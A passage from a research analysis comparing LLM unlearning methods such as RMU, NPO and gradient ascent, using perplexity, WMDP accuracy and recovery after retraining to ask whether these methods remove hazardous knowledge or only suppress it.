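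The size of the shift does not measure damage. GA has a smaller shift than RMU on the forget text, although it raised perplexity there by a factor of 10⁷². The gap between the forget and adjacent shifts also does not predict which method loses more accuracy on related exam questions. Across twelve methods, Ataee and Triantafillou found almost no correlation between this gap and the corresponding gap in accuracy (−0.13). NPO's adjacent shift was twice RMU's, yet NPO lost 16% of its accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security, compared with 28% for RMU. But NPO had also forgotten less, and these scores come from samples of only 40 questions per set.

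The measure agrees best with behaviour when computed on generic text, since methods with a large shift there also did badly on the rest of MMLU. The next table compares the WikiText perplexity of four models, again as a multiple of the original model's.

| Model | RMU | NPO | GradDiff | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 115 | 630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 7.1 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
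| Zephyr-7B | 1.1 | 89 | 36 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 29 | 10 |

RMU left ordinary prose intact in all four models, while NPO clearly damaged it in two. This is good evidence for RMU, but the comparison with GA and GradDiff is not very fair. Both had a KL retain term with a weight of only 1, far below the tuned value for GA in *Beyond Forgetting*, whereas NPO's retain weight was 50 and RMU's was 1,200.

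We can't judge how well RMU preserves utility from the Qwen3-32B result, because RMU hardly changed that model. Its shifts on the forget and adjacent texts were 0.06% and 0.03%, and its accuracy on WMDP did not fall. The likely reason is a poorly chosen steering coefficient. Ataee and Triantafillou used 6.5, the value chosen for Zephyr-7B, for every model, while Li and colleagues needed 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral. If Qwen's activations were already longer than 6.5, RMU would have failed as it did in Zephyr's deeper layers.

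Even on Zephyr, where 6.5 suits the model, RMU's shift was about as large on adjacent text (22.6%) as on the forget text (22.1%). NPO was very selective when it removed Harry Potter text from Llama-3.1-8B, with a shift of 13.29% on the forget text and 0.03% on neighbouring text. How far the changes spread therefore depends on the target and the model as well as the method.

RMU probably doesn't need its restriction to three layers to preserve a model's performance on ordinary prose. Ataee and Triantafillou trained every method in the tables through LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) on the attention and MLP parts of all layers, and RMU still didn't hurt performance on WikiText. The layers above the target still could not change, though, and that may be the part of the restriction that matters.

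### Whether output-loss methods also detect and suppress

In RMU, the early layers appear to detect a kind of text, and the added vector then stops the model from using what it knows about it. Output-loss methods may do much the same, because neither the forget loss nor the retain loss requires the model to erase a fact, and an easy way to satisfy both is to learn to tell the two kinds of text apart and suppress one of them. If so, the two families share a mechanism and differ in how precisely they detect the target and how much of the network the suppression disturbs. The backdoor explanation of why a single virology term can derail the answer to a harmless question also applies to both families.

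The NPO model based on Llama-3.1-8B fits this description well. Its perplexity rose by a factor of 10³¹ on hazardous text but by only 7% on WikiText, so it had not lost its general grasp of English. In the Qwen3-32B models, NPO raised perplexity on the forget text by a factor of 10⁴⁰ and GradDiff by 10⁶⁹, yet both models answered WMDP questions at least as well as the original. They had learned to suppress research papers and code, but exam questions on the same subjects didn't trigger the suppression, so the models could still answer them.

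Other results fit this explanation less well. GA and GradDiff raised WikiText perplexity at least tenfold in all four models, so the suppression spread well beyond whatever they learned to detect. NPO's score of zero on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-14B is also hard to explain this way, since school arithmetic doesn't resemble virology. WikiText perplexity could miss such damage because measuring it doesn't require the model to generate text.

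If the detect-and-suppress account is right, the retain term trains the model which text not to suppress. This agrees with the ablations, in which removing the term destroyed general knowledge even with a bounded forget loss. RMU's advantage would then come from a strong retain term and from suppression that leaves the output layers unchanged. But the account is hard to disprove, because any method that affects one text more than another could be said to detect and suppress it. A stronger test would locate the part of the network that detects the text.

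### Does RMU preserve utility because it removes little?

RMU may do little harm because it removes little. Ataee and Triantafillou provide some support for this. They gave each unlearned Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of further training on forget text, and the RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points of WMDP accuracy, roughly everything it had lost. (GA's accuracy fell by 55% to about chance, which implies an original score of about 56%, so RMU's 48% drop was about 27 points.) Qwen3-32B is an extreme case, since RMU left its general abilities intact but removed nothing.

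Output-loss methods also leave a lot of knowledge behind. Among the five methods that changed Llama-3.1-8B without severely damaging it, including NPO and SimNPO, the gains from further training ranged from 6 to 30 points. These gains aren't a reliable way to rank how thoroughly the methods remove knowledge, because a model that has lost little has little to regain, and NPO had lost only about 16 points. The ranking also depends on the kind of further training, as Fan and colleagues found when they compared NPO with RMU.

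GA and GradDiff regained almost nothing on Llama-3.1-8B, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because both models had also been reduced to guessing on general questions. On Zephyr, further training raised the GA model's accuracy by 16.5 points on WMDP and from 26.3% to 54.5% on general questions. The training had repaired a broken model that still held much of its knowledge.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, using Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single deletion request, GA, GradDiff and NPO all lowered accuracy on the forget set, but brief further training restored most of it. They also compared the activations in each layer before and after GA. The main directions along which the activations vary had hardly changed, so the model still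 represented the text in much the same way.

Their explanation is that a small change near the final layer can greatly alter word probabilities while leaving the rest of the network intact. Output-loss methods could therefore hide knowledge near the end of the network, much as RMU hides it near the beginning.

The next table shows accuracy after many deletion requests in a row. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

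| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, after further training | Retain set, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| GradDiff, 0.000005 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 82.7 | 65.5 |
| GA, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GradDiff with WAGLE, 0.00002 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 46.9 | 58.3 |

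The GradDiff model in the second row had lost nearly all its accuracy on the text it was meant to keep, but it recovered all of it, along with its accuracy on the text it was meant to forget. GradDiff had severely reduced the model's utility without permanently removing any knowledge, so low utility is not evidence of thorough removal. RMU's better scores therefore can't be due simply to its hiding knowledge that other methods erase.

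The activations also distinguished the GA run that recovered from the one that didn't, which accuracy alone could not do because both runs had lost most of their accuracy on both sets. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activation had moved along the two main directions of variation. On forget text, the distance was about 12 in the run that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't.

A weaker version of the inference is still plausible, namely that lasting removal reduces utility more than hiding does, whichever method a developer uses. WAGLE, in the last row of the table, comes closest to lasting, targeted removal. It trains only the weights that influence the forget set most, and further training restored only a little of what the model had lost on that set. The model also lost 9.6 points on the retain set and recovered 2.4 of them. However, this test was easier to pass than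 the others because the further training used retain text instead of forget text.

Most comparisons between RMU and output-loss methods match them on WMDP accuracy right after unlearning, when the models may still contain much of the knowledge. RMU's lead in those comparisons holds for a company that keeps the model on its own servers and only needs to stop users from accessing the knowledge, but it may not carry over to cases where the knowledge must be removed. Testing this would require matching the methods on how much of the knowledge their models have after a fixed amount of retraining, and then comparing the models' utility.
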